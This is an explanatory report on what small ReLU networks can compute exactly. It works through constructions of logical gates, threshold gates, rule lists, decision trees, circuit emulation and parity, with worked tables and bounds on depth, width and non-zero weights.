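# What small ReLU networks can represent: depth, width and sparsity bounds for logical and discrete rules

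## What a ReLU network computes and how its size is counted

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network in which each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last step, max(0, z), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is one of the most popular activation functions in machine learning. Because the operation is simple, some questions about these networks have exact answers, such as whether a network can compute the rule "output 1 if an odd number of these bits are 1" without error, and how many layers, units and connections the smallest such network needs. The answers help in checking that a network obeys a rule and in rewriting a network as a logical formula.

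The link between networks and logic goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), which modelled a nerve cell as an all-or-none device that fires when enough of its inputs fire and no inhibitory input fires. The paper proved that every loop-free net of such cells can be described by a formula of propositional logic (AND, OR and NOT, with time delays), and that every formula of a suitable kind describes such a net. Circuit theory still uses a close relative of this cell, the threshold gate, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A threshold circuit is a network of these gates.

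### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, x and y. Three neurons read them:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, y), c = max(0, −y).

Three more neurons read a, b and c:

p = max(0, −a + b − c), q = max(0, b), r = max(0, c).

The output is q − p − r.

Each of the six lines with a max is a neuron. The numbers that multiply its inputs are its weights, and the constant it adds is its bias (every bias here is zero). Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer. The two layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The output layer takes a weighted sum and applies no ReLU.

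With x = 1 and y = 3, the first layer gives a = 1, b = 3, c = 0. The second gives p = 2, q = 3, r = 0, so the output is 1. With x = 2 and y = 1, the first layer gives a = 2, b = 1, c = 0. The second gives p = max(0, −1) = 0 and q = 1, so the output is also 1. A little algebra shows that the network computes min(y, max(0, x)) for all real x and y. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) work through the same network with the output signs reversed in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*.

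An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on (positive) and which are off. In the first calculation the pattern was on, on, off, on, on, off. Once the pattern is fixed, every max disappears, because a neuron that is on passes its sum through unchanged and a neuron that is off contributes zero. The network then computes a linear formula plus a constant. For the pattern above, which holds exactly when x > 0 and y > x, the formula is x.

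Any ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so it has finitely many patterns and finitely many formulas. Its output doesn't jump at the border between two patterns, because max(0, z) is continuous and so are sums of continuous functions. A ReLU network therefore computes a continuous piecewise-linear (CPWL) function, meaning a continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces. The six neurons in the example network could in principle show 64 patterns, but only seven occur, and they yield the three formulas 0, x and y. Papers that count the "linear regions" of a network sometimes count patterns and sometimes count flat pieces. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use, which give from three to seven regions for this network.

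Conversely, Arora, Basu and colleagues proved in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) that every CPWL function can be computed exactly by some ReLU network. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues have since shown in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* (2026) that two hidden layers are always enough. On real inputs, then, ReLU networks compute exactly the CPWL functions, and the open questions are about size.

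### Boolean functions

A Boolean function takes a string of n bits to a single bit. Its truth table lists the output for each of the 2^n possible inputs. Feeding bits to the small network produces this one:

| x | y | first layer | second layer | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |

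That is the truth table of AND. A truth table for n bits has 2^n rows, and the output in each row can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n bits. The count is 16 for two bits, about 4.3 billion for five, and a 309-digit number for ten.

### Counting the size

The small network has two hidden layers, six neurons and a width of three, where width is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer. Papers define depth differently. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines it as the number of hidden layers, so this network has depth two. Stargalla and colleagues also count the output layer, which would give it depth three. This report uses the textbook's definition and converts figures from papers that include the output layer.

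The other main measure is the number of non-zero weights, biases included. The small network has three in its first layer, five in its second and three at the output, eleven in all. A zero weight is a missing connection, so this number measures how much wiring the network has. Circuit theorists call the connections wires and usually leave biases out, which changes the total by at most one per neuron. Some authors instead count every entry of the weight matrices, including zeros. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) does so, on the ground that the non-zero count is less relevant in practice, and this gives the small network 25 parameters.

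The total and non-zero parameter counts can differ greatly for a network that follows a logical procedure. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) describes a hand-built network that sorts a list of numbers by repeatedly comparing pairs. Its largest version has 107 layers and 112 billion parameters, of which 15.4 million, or about one in 7,000, are non-zero. The rest are zero because each neuron needs only the few numbers it compares. The non-zero count is therefore the better guide to how complicated a rule is.

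All these numbers describe a particular network, and many networks can compute the same function. The single neuron max(0, x + y − 1) also computes AND on bits, with one hidden layer and four non-zero weights (two at the input, a bias and one at the output). Saying that a function "needs" a certain size means that every network that computes it has at least that size. Such lower bounds are usually much harder to prove than upper bounds, for which one construction is enough.

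Weight precision is another resource. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, say that a network has B-bit weights when every weight is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both below 2^B in absolute value. The kind of fraction can matter too. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) shows that a network with two hidden layers and rational weights can compute the largest of ten, eleven or twelve real numbers, but that no such network can do so if every weight must be a finite decimal. Computers store weights as binary fractions, which are all finite decimals, so ordinary floating-point format cannot store the two-layer network's weights exactly.

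With some activation functions, a network can use more precise weights instead of more neurons. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) constructs one for which the best achievable error, at fixed depth, depends on the width squared times the number of bits per weight. ReLU does not allow this trade, because at fixed width and depth the error cannot fall below a certain level, however large or precise the weights are.

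### What it means to compute a rule

When its inputs are bits, the small network computes AND exactly, with output 0 or 1. This is exact representation, the strictest standard, and many results use a weaker one.

A looser standard requires only that the output fall on the right side of a cut-off. Krishnan and Mossel say that a network "Boolean-computes" a function when its output exceeds 1/2 exactly when the function is 1. An intermediate standard also requires a margin. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), which studies a smooth relative of the threshold gate, uses a cut-off θ and a gap ε such that the output is at most θ when the function is 0 and more than θ + ε when it is 1. The gap counts as noticeable if it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as the number of bits n grows.

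A network can compute the rule "the first n-bit number is larger than the second" with no hidden neurons. If X and Y are the two bit strings read as binary fractions, the weighted sum 1/2 + X − Y is above 1/2 exactly when the rule holds. But when X exceeds Y by the smallest possible amount, the output exceeds 1/2 by only 2^(−n). At n = 30 that is about one part in a billion, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds away. The paper that proves the sigmoid bounds concedes that margins this small may be infeasible on real hardware, but defends the no-margin standard as natural for theory.

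If a network computes a function with cut-off θ and gap ε, adding one hidden layer of two neurons can make its output exactly 0 or 1. Given the original output z, the new network returns max(0, (z − θ)/ε) − max(0, (z − θ)/ε − 1), which is 0 when z ≤ θ and 1 when z ≥ θ + ε. This requires weights of about 1/ε, which is 2^n in the comparison example.

An exact construction is the strongest kind because it also meets the two looser standards. An impossibility proof is strongest when it shows that no small network can get even the cut-off right, since this also rules out small networks that meet the stricter standards.

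It also matters whether the network must be correct only on bit inputs, which are the 2^n strings of zeros and ones, or on real inputs, which are all points of a continuous space. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so if it takes only the values 0 and 1 on all real inputs, it must be constant. A nonconstant network can therefore have exact Boolean output only on bit inputs or other sets of separated points.

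Conversely, two networks can agree on every bit string and differ on inputs in between. The six-neuron network and the single neuron max(0, x + y − 1) both compute AND, yet at x = y = 1/2 the first outputs 1/2 and the second outputs 0. A function can also be harder to compute on real inputs than on bits. Mukherjee and Basu proved in 2017 that no network with one hidden layer computes max(0, x, y) for all real x and y. On bits the same function is OR, and 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) computes it with one neuron. A network that is right on all real inputs is right on bits, so an impossibility proof for bits also covers real inputs. The converses of both statements are false.

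### Why universality does not settle size

The claim that neural networks can compute anything usually refers to a group of theorems from around 1989. Cybenko (1989) proved in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* that networks with one hidden layer of S-shaped units can approximate any continuous function on the unit cube as closely as one likes. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) reached a similar result by a different method in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* and noted that it covers every Boolean function.

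Cybenko's theorem gives no bound on the number of units or the size of the weights, because its proof does not construct a network. Cybenko instead assumes that these networks cannot approximate some continuous function and derives a contradiction. He suspected that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues also left open how many units a given accuracy requires.

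A hidden layer of N S-shaped units can match any values at N chosen points exactly, provided the units actually reach 0 and 1. One such unit is the ramp, which rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line and which two ReLU neurons reproduce as max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1). A Boolean function of n bits has 2^n input points, so 2 × 2^n ReLU neurons always suffice to compute it. This amounts to storing the truth table with one ramp per row, which takes about two trillion neurons at 40 bits.

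Some functions do not allow a much smaller network. If each network, including its wiring and weights, is described in S bits, there are at most 2^S networks, so S must be at least 2^n to cover all 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n inputs. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, show that roughly 5 × 2^n non-zero weights are enough for every Boolean function when n is large. They replace each gate in a known circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates for the function with a few ReLU neurons.

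These bounds describe the worst case, a truth table with no pattern. The rules people write down, such as "at least half of the bits are 1", have a lot of pattern, and their networks can be far smaller. Universality theorems don't help determine how much smaller, so that has to be worked out for each rule.

A network can represent a rule if suitable weights exist. Learning the rule means finding such weights from examples, and their existence does not guarantee that training will succeed. Hornik and colleagues already distinguished the two, listing inadequate learning and too few hidden units as separate reasons why a network might fail.

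Petersen and Zech give the example of the network max(0, b − max(0, x)), which has one adjustable bias b. With b = 1, it computes a ramp that falls from 1 to 0. With b = −1, the output is 0 for every x, and small changes to b leave it at 0. Gradient-based training adjusts each weight in whatever direction reduces the error. If it starts from b = −1, the gradient is zero, so b never changes and training does not find the ramp, even though the architecture can represent it.

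Limited data can also prevent training from finding a small network that represents the target function. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) proves lower bounds on the number of samples that any method needs to recover functions that ReLU networks approximate efficiently. Lower bounds on size still apply to trained networks, because training cannot make a network compute a function that no network of its size can represent.

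## Building logical rules out of ReLU neurons

The neuron max(0, x + y − 1), which computes AND on two bits, extends to any number of bits. Add k bits and subtract k − 1. The result is 1 if every bit is 1 and zero or negative otherwise, so

AND(x1, …, xk) = max(0, x1 + … + xk − (k − 1)).

The other logical connectives have similar formulas. They let anyone write a rule on bits as a network without training, and give an upper bound on the number of layers, neurons and non-zero weights the rule needs.

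### The basic gates

NOT x is 1 − x, which needs no neuron of its own. Wherever a neuron would read NOT x with weight 1, it reads x with weight −1 and its bias rises by 1. OR is 1 unless all the bits are 0:

OR(x1, …, xk) = 1 − max(0, 1 − (x1 + … + xk)).

XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, takes two neurons:

XOR(x, y) = max(0, x + y) − 2 max(0, x + y − 1).

| x | y | AND | OR | XOR |
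|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | max(0, −1) = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

A ReLU network can compute AND of two bits with four non-zero weights, OR with five and XOR with seven. Other constructions are larger. For example, Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, builds XOR as the AND of "not both" and "at least one", which takes three layers of neurons instead of one.

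Some rules count instead, such as "at least two of these three bits are 1". These are threshold gates. Let z be the weighted sum minus the threshold, so that the gate should output 1 when z ≥ 0. Krishnan and Mossel compute it as

max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z).

For "at least two of three", z is x1 + x2 + x3 − 2:

| bits equal to 1 | z | max(0, z + 1) | max(0, z) | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
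| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The formula gives a fraction when z is between −1 and 0, so z has to be an integer. Integer weights ensure this, and Muroga showed that every threshold gate on m bits has an equivalent with integer weights of at most about m log m bits. So every threshold gate can be built from two neurons, however many inputs it has. The next layer can subtract one neuron's output from the other's in its own weighted sum. A threshold circuit of depth d in which each gate reads only the level below therefore becomes a ReLU network with d hidden layers and two neurons per gate.

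### A switch between two numbers

A rule may also use a bit to choose between two real values, u if x = 0 and v if x = 1. If u and v both lie between 0 and some constant M, two neurons do it:

max(0, u − Mx) + max(0, v − M(1 − x)).

When x = 0, the left term is u and the right term is max(0, v − M), which is 0. When x = 1, the left term is 0 and the right term is v. Krishnan and Mossel prove this for u and v that are fixed multiples of one variable a. With u = 2a, v = 5a, a = 3 and M = 15, the switch outputs 6 for x = 0 and 15 for x = 1.

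M has to be large enough. With M = 5 in the same example, x = 1 gives max(0, 6 − 5) + 15 = 16 instead of 15, because subtracting 5 doesn't fully cancel the unwanted 6. Any ReLU network that makes this selection needs u and v to be bounded. Changing x from 0 to 1 can change a given network's output by at most some fixed amount, but without bounds the gap between u and v could be arbitrarily large.

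*Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) gives a gate for a value u of either sign that outputs u when a bit e is 1 and 0 when e is 0. The formula is max(0, u − C(1 − e)) − max(0, −u − C(1 − e)), where C is an upper bound on |u|.

Krishnan and Mossel chain n switches, each feeding the next, to multiply n numbers selected by n bits. If each number is at most B, with B at least 1, they set M to B^n, which takes about n log B bits to write down. They count two neurons per layer, which omits the neurons that carry bits to later switches. In a strictly layered network, a neuron takes input only from the layer below, so a bit must be copied through each layer until it reaches the switch that uses it. Copying a bit x takes one neuron and one weight per layer, since max(0, x) = x when x is 0 or 1.

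### A rule worked in full

Take the rule "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and not x4)". The AND formula gives one neuron per bracket. In the bracket with the NOT, the 1 in 1 − x4 cancels the bias of −1 and leaves x3 − x4:

p = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), q = max(0, x3 − x4).

A third neuron, in a second hidden layer, handles the OR:

r = max(0, 1 − p − q), output = 1 − r.

The 16 possible inputs fall into four kinds:

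| x1 and x2 | x3 and not x4 | p | q | r | output | number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| true | false | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| false | true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| true | true | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rule uses three neurons, two hidden layers and ten non-zero weights, with three of the weights in p, two in q, three in r and two at the output.

The OR neuron is there only because p + q equals 2 in the last row. If the output need only fall on the right side of 1/2, p + q is already good enough, with one hidden layer and seven non-zero weights. Exactness in one hidden layer is also possible if no two brackets can be true together. The rule is equivalent to "(x1 and x2), or (not x1 and x3 and not x4), or (x1 and not x2 and x3 and not x4)", and the network

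max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + max(0, x3 − x1 − x4) + max(0, x1 − x2 + x3 − x4 − 1)

computes it with three neurons and 14 non-zero weights. Here one layer less costs four weights more.

### Rule lists and decision trees

The same construction covers any list of rules of the form "if all these conditions hold, answer yes", where the answer is no if none applies. Logicians call this an OR of ANDs. Bates states that a list of m rules needs m neurons for the rules and then a step for the OR. If the rules contain L conditions in total, the network has two hidden layers and at most L + 2m + 3 non-zero weights. If the rules are mutually exclusive, a plain sum can replace the OR step, which leaves one hidden layer and at most L + 2m non-zero weights. Both bounds grow linearly with the written length of the list.

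Every Boolean function has such a list of rules, since each row of its truth table with output 1 can serve as a rule. Some functions need long lists, such as parity of n bits, which needs 2^(n−1) rules although far smaller networks compute it.

A list can also be ordered: if A then yes, otherwise if B then no, otherwise if C then yes, otherwise no. One neuron per rule still detects whether its condition holds. Give the three detectors the weights 4, −2 and 1, and let z be their weighted sum. Each weight is larger in magnitude than all the later ones combined, so z is positive exactly when the first rule that applies gives yes, and max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) converts z to 0 or 1. This takes m + 2 neurons for m rules, but the largest weight is 2^(m−1). A list of 60 rules can then need sums accurate to 60 binary digits, more than the 53 that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps. Working up from the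 bottom of the list avoids large weights but takes a layer per rule. If a is the answer so far, "if C then no" replaces it with max(0, a − C), and "if C then yes" replaces it with 1 − max(0, 1 − a − C).

A decision tree asks one question at a time and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. If the questions are about bits, the path to each leaf is an AND, and exactly one path is true for any input. One neuron per leaf, weighted by the leaf's value, therefore computes the tree with one hidden layer. Alternatively, a switch can stand at each branching point and pass the chosen value upwards. Consider a full tree that asks about ten bits in turn and has 1,024 leaves:

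| | hidden layers | neurons | non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| one neuron per leaf | 1 | 1,024 | about 12,300 |
| switches | 9 | 1,058 | about 3,400 |

The bottom row of tests needs no switches, because a choice between two constants is a linear function of the bit. The switch count includes 36 neurons that only carry bits upwards. The leaf network uses more weights because each of its neurons repeats all ten tests on its path, whereas a switch performs a test once for everything below it.

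Many trees split on measurements, as in "temperature at least 37.5". Their output jumps at the split, so no ReLU network can match them at every real input. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) notes that any regression tree (a tree with numbers at its leaves) is a neural network with a particular activation function, and that ReLU networks differ in cutting the input space into shards, not boxes. On numbers stored in steps of 2^(−q), though, a ReLU network can make the split exactly. Kratsios and colleagues test "x is at least a" with

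max(0, 1 − max(0, 2^(q+1)(a − x))),

which has two neurons and at most five non-zero weights. The weight 2^(q+1) makes the output fall from 1 to 0 within a single step of the grid.

These constructions may not be the smallest possible, and finding the smallest network is hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to minimize the number of neurons a two-hidden-layer network needs to approximate a given ReLU network on real inputs.

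### Replacing every gate in a circuit

Kratsios and colleagues turn this gate-by-gate method into a general theorem about circuits. A circuit is a set of elementary operations, called gates, each applied to the circuit's inputs or the results of earlier gates. The theorem covers circuits built from a fixed list of gates: logical connectives, bit shifts, addition, multiplication, minimum, maximum, median and tests such as "x = a". Replacing each gate with a small ReLU network that computes it, while keeping the wiring, gives a network that computes the same function as the circuit. The network's size is the sum of the sizes of the replacements.

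Replacing Boolean gates with ReLU networks works because each replacement is exact. Each gate's network outputs exactly 0 or 1, and the next gate's network is correct on those inputs, so errors cannot build up. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, similarly proves that, at a fixed precision, any function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has a network of polynomial size. Poggio also allows approximate gates and therefore has to bound how errors grow. If each of L steps can multiply the error in its input by a factor K greater than 1, the total error can reach roughly L × K^(L−1) times the error of one step.

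A ReLU network can add two B-bit binary numbers a and b in B rounds, with one hidden layer per round. Each round replaces a with XOR(a, b), which is the sum without carries, and b with AND(a, b) shifted one place to the left, which holds the carries. For 1 + 7 in four bits, the pair (0001, 0111) becomes (0110, 0010), then (0100, 0100), then (0000, 1000), then (1000, 0000), which gives 1000, or 8. XOR and AND use the same two neurons per bit, so each hidden layer has 2B neurons.

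Shortest paths in a graph are a larger case. Given the lengths of all direct links between k places, the task is to find the shortest distance between every pair. Kratsios and colleagues obtain a single network with on the order of k³ non-zero weights that works for every graph on k places. A missing link counts as a very long one. The standard procedure takes each place m in turn and replaces each distance d(i, j) by the smaller of d(i, j) and d(i, m) + d(m, j). In ReLU form this is

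max(0, d(i, j)) − max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, m) − d(m, j)),

which costs two neurons and at most eight non-zero weights per update. For 100 places that comes to about four million non-zero weights in 100 hidden layers. Cubic size is known to be the best possible for circuits made only of minimum and addition. That does not settle the matter for ReLU networks, which can also subtract.

ReLU networks can also simulate Turing machines, the standard model of a general computer. For a fixed input length, a classical conversion turns T steps of the machine into a circuit of roughly T log T gates. The network of Kratsios and colleagues takes a time t as an additional input and returns the machine's state at that step. It contains a separate circuit for every t up to T and selects the right one, which raises the size to about T² log T. For 1,000 steps, ignoring constants, that is about ten million units,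 compared with ten thousand for computing only the final state.

A longer computation needs a bigger network under this theorem. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, avoid this by feeding a network's output back in as its input. For every Turing machine, they construct one fixed network, four neurons wide, that is applied repeatedly to simulate the machine for as long as it runs. The machine's memory is stored in the digits of real numbers, so the required precision grows with the memory. Bates implements an older construction of this kind, by Siegelmann and Sontag, and calculates that its one-layer version can remove about nine symbols from memory in 64-bit arithmetic before rounding errors make it unreliable.

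Kratsios and colleagues also treat circuits that flip coins and are right with probability above one half. They run many copies and take the majority. A counting argument shows that some fixed sequence of coin flips makes the majority right on every input, so they can build those flips into the network, though the argument does not identify the sequence. With B input bits and K gates, the network's depth is about 33BK. Nearly all of that depth comes from their majority gate, which they build from a median and which takes roughly 11n/2 layers for n bits. The threshold gate above computes majority with two neurons in one layer, so some of the theorem's upper bounds on network size are very loose.

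One entry in their list of gates is also wrong. For "a implies b" they give max(0, 1 − a − b), which computes "neither a nor b" and so outputs 0 when a = 0 and b = 1, although the implication is true there. The correct formula, 1 − max(0, a − b), also needs one neuron, so the error does not affect the theorem.

### Assumptions about digital arithmetic

Kratsios and colleagues state that the emulation is exact on any digital computer. They model a computer's numbers as an evenly spaced grid, where each number has a sign, q + 1 binary digits before the point and q after it. For q = 2, the grid runs from −7.75 to 7.75 in steps of 0.25. Results that overflow wrap around, so 6 + 3 gives 1. The network's weights have one more level of precision than the data. Ordinary floating-point numbers are spaced unevenly and do not wrap around, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to them.

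The grid matters most for multiplication. The product of two real variables is not piecewise linear, so no ReLU network can compute it exactly on a continuous range. On the grid, a network can convert the numbers to bits, multiply them by shifting and adding, and convert the result back. Logical gates, sums and minima don't need these steps, so the shortest-path network is exact for all non-negative real distances.

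Converting to bits can be the step that needs the most weights. The converter that Kratsios and colleagues build has a number of non-zero weights proportional to the largest number on the grid, which for 32-bit data means hundreds of millions. A much smaller converter uses the threshold gate to test whether the top bit is 1, subtracts that bit's value if so, and repeats for the next bit. For 11 in four bits, the tests against 8, 4, 2 and 1 give 1, 0, 1, 1. This takes a few neurons per bit, plus those needed to carry earlier results forward.

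### Whether any reasoning task is out of reach

Kratsios and colleagues conclude from the theorem that "no reasoning task lies beyond the reach of neural networks". This is true in the sense that a suitable network exists for any fixed input length and precision, but the reason has little to do with reasoning. There are finitely many possible inputs, so a network can store the answers. Their second theorem constructs such a network by placing a spike at every grid point, and they call its worst-case size "wildly infeasible". For two 16-bit inputs, the grid has about four billion points.

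A network can store a task's answers even when no algorithm computes them. For example, no algorithm decides, for every computer program, whether it eventually halts. But there are finitely many programs of up to 40 bits, so some network gives the correct answer for all of them, though no general method produces the weights for every length. The existence of a network that stores the answers therefore does not show that networks can feasibly do the task.

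The theorem is more informative when a good algorithm exists, because it then gives a network of comparable size that a program can write out. Bates's software writes out such networks for Turing machines. For a machine with six states and five symbols that checks whether brackets balance, it creates 30 neurons, one for each rule of the form "if the state is X and the symbol is Y".

When the best known algorithm is slow, the network is correspondingly large. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard exact method for the travelling salesman problem (find the shortest round trip through k cities) at about k² × 2^k operations, which is 419 million for 20 cities and about 1.8 quadrillion for 40. Statements with "for all" also need large networks. To check that a property holds for every string of B bits, the 2025 construction makes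 2^B copies of the network that tests the property and takes the minimum of their outputs.

The 2026 paper calls the earlier framework "intrinsically finite-state" and extends the approach to real-valued inputs, allowing a small error. Its size counts don't include weight precision or training time.

The 2025 paper assumes unlimited perfect data and idealized training, so it does not address the difficulty of training. *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2020) studies how to recover an unknown ReLU network from random real-valued inputs and the network's outputs. Earlier work had proved that a broad family of methods, including idealized versions of gradient descent, cannot do this in polynomial time even for some networks with a single small hidden layer. The 2020 paper gives a different algorithm that succeeds on those networks, in time polynomial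 in the number of input variables but exponential in the size of the network.

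## What one hidden layer can represent

The rows of a truth table are mutually exclusive rules, so one hidden layer can hold any truth table.

### One neuron per row

For each row, the AND formula, with a NOT wherever the row has a 0, gives a neuron that outputs 1 on that row and 0 on every other. For the row 101, the neuron is max(0, x1 − x2 + x3 − 1). The function is the sum of these neurons, each weighted by the function's value on its row. These values can be any real numbers, so 2^n neurons suffice for any real-valued function of n bits, as Mukherjee and Basu (2017) point out in *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates*.

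Boolean functions need at most half as many neurons. Rows with value 0 need no neuron, and if more than half of the rows have value 1, the network can detect the 0 rows instead and output 1 minus the sum. That leaves at most 2^(n−1) neurons, or 524,288 for 20 bits. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) reach the same bound in *Neural Networks are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*. They also spread the table over l hidden layers of 2^(n−1)/l + n + 1 neurons each, where the extra n + 1 are enough to copy the input bits to the next layer and carry a running total. With eight layers, the width for 20 bits falls to 65,557, but the total number of neurons rises slightly.

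One hidden layer can represent any rule on bit inputs if it is wide enough, so depth affects only how large the network has to be. This doesn't hold for real inputs, where no network with one hidden layer can compute max(0, x, y), however wide it is.

Most truth tables need an exponentially wide layer. Mukherjee and Basu use a count by Maass, which implies that w ReLU neurons followed by a cut-off can compute at most about 2^((wn)² log(wn)) Boolean functions of n bits. There are 2^(2^n) such functions, so nearly all of them need a width of at least 2^(n/2), up to factors polynomial in n. A much narrower layer can be enough for rules with some pattern.

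### Parity as a zigzag

Built row by row, parity takes all 2^(n−1) neurons. But it depends only on the sum s = x1 + … + xn, and as s runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, the answer alternates between 0 and 1. A ReLU network can draw that zigzag by changing the slope at each integer:

parity = max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2) − … ± 2 max(0, s − (n − 1)).

The first neuron makes the graph rise with slope 1. The second turns the slope to −1, the third turns it back to 1, and so on. For n = 4:

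| s | max(0, s) | −2 max(0, s − 1) | +2 max(0, s − 2) | −2 max(0, s − 3) | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −6 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

This takes n neurons, so 20 bits need 20 neurons instead of 524,288. Mukherjee and Basu describe the same zigzag with one more neuron, which flattens the graph beyond s = n. Bits don't need that neuron because their sum never exceeds n. Every neuron is connected to every bit, so the number of connections grows as n². An extra layer can reduce that number.

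The same construction works for any function of n bits that depends only on s, the number of bits equal to 1. The output bias sets the value at s = 0 and each neuron sets one change of slope, so n neurons are always enough.

A neuron that reads only s adds one bend to the graph, and the zigzag has to turn at each of the n − 1 integers strictly between 0 and n, so a network of such neurons needs at least n − 1 of them. This argument does not cover neurons that weight the bits unequally. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron with no output layer cannot compute parity on two or more bits, whatever its weights. To output 0 on the all-zero string, the neuron needs a bias b of at most 0. To output 1 on a string with a single 1, it needs a weight of 1 − b on that bit. On a string with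 two 1s it then outputs 2 − b, which is at least 2, when it should output 0.

### Functions as sums of parities

Parities are also building blocks for other functions. Recode each bit as +1 (for 0) or −1 (for 1). The product of a set of recoded bits is +1 if an even number of the original bits are 1 and −1 if an odd number are, so it equals 1 minus twice their parity. Every function f of n bits has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of such products, with one term for each subset S of the positions:

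f(x) = Σ f̂(S) × (product of the x_i with i in S).

This is the Fourier expansion of f. The coefficient f̂(S) is the average, over all inputs, of f(x) times the product for S, so it measures how closely f follows that parity.

A network can represent the expansion with a separate zigzag for each non-empty subset that has a non-zero coefficient, using one neuron per element. The empty subset's constant term goes into the output bias. The total number of neurons is the sum of these subsets' sizes, and Mukherjee and Basu's bound for one hidden layer is the smaller of this total and 2^n.

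Suppose the first of 19 bits determines whether the output is the parity of the next nine bits or of the last nine. Let P and Q be the products of the bits in these two groups. The rule's expansion is ½P + ½x1P + ½Q − ½x1Q, with subsets of sizes 9, 10, 9 and 10, so 38 neurons compute the rule, compared with 262,144 for the row-by-row network.

The Fourier construction can also use far more neurons than necessary. AND has a non-zero coefficient for every subset of the input bits, so the construction uses n × 2^(n−1) neurons (5,120 for ten bits), although one neuron can compute AND. For "at least two of three bits are 1", the Fourier network has six neurons, the row-by-row network has four, and the threshold gate has two.

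Chen and colleagues use the same expansion in a deep network. Each layer multiplies one more bit into the product using the identity xy = |x + y| − |y|, which holds when x and y are each +1 or −1. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons. The zigzag computes the same products in a single layer.

### ReLU neurons against threshold neurons

Two ReLU neurons can compute any threshold gate on bits, so replacing a layer of threshold gates with ReLU neurons at most doubles its width. Conversely, a ReLU neuron on n bits is a weighted sum of n + 1 threshold gates. Let z be the neuron's weighted sum plus bias. Its output is z when z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, which equals the bias times the test "z ≥ 0", plus each weight times the test "z ≥ 0 and x_i = 1". Each test is a single threshold gate, because adding a large enough number to both the weight on x_i and the threshold enforces x_i = 1. *Expressiveness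 of Rectifier Networks* (Pan and Srikumar, 2016) cites a similar result by Martens and colleagues, in which a quadratic number of threshold units suffices.

When the output is a number, replacing ReLU neurons with threshold gates sometimes requires about n times as many units. Mukherjee and Basu give the example of the function that reads n bits as a binary number. It is linear, so two ReLU neurons can compute it. It takes 2^n different values, and a weighted sum of w threshold gates takes at most 2^w, so a threshold network needs at least n gates.

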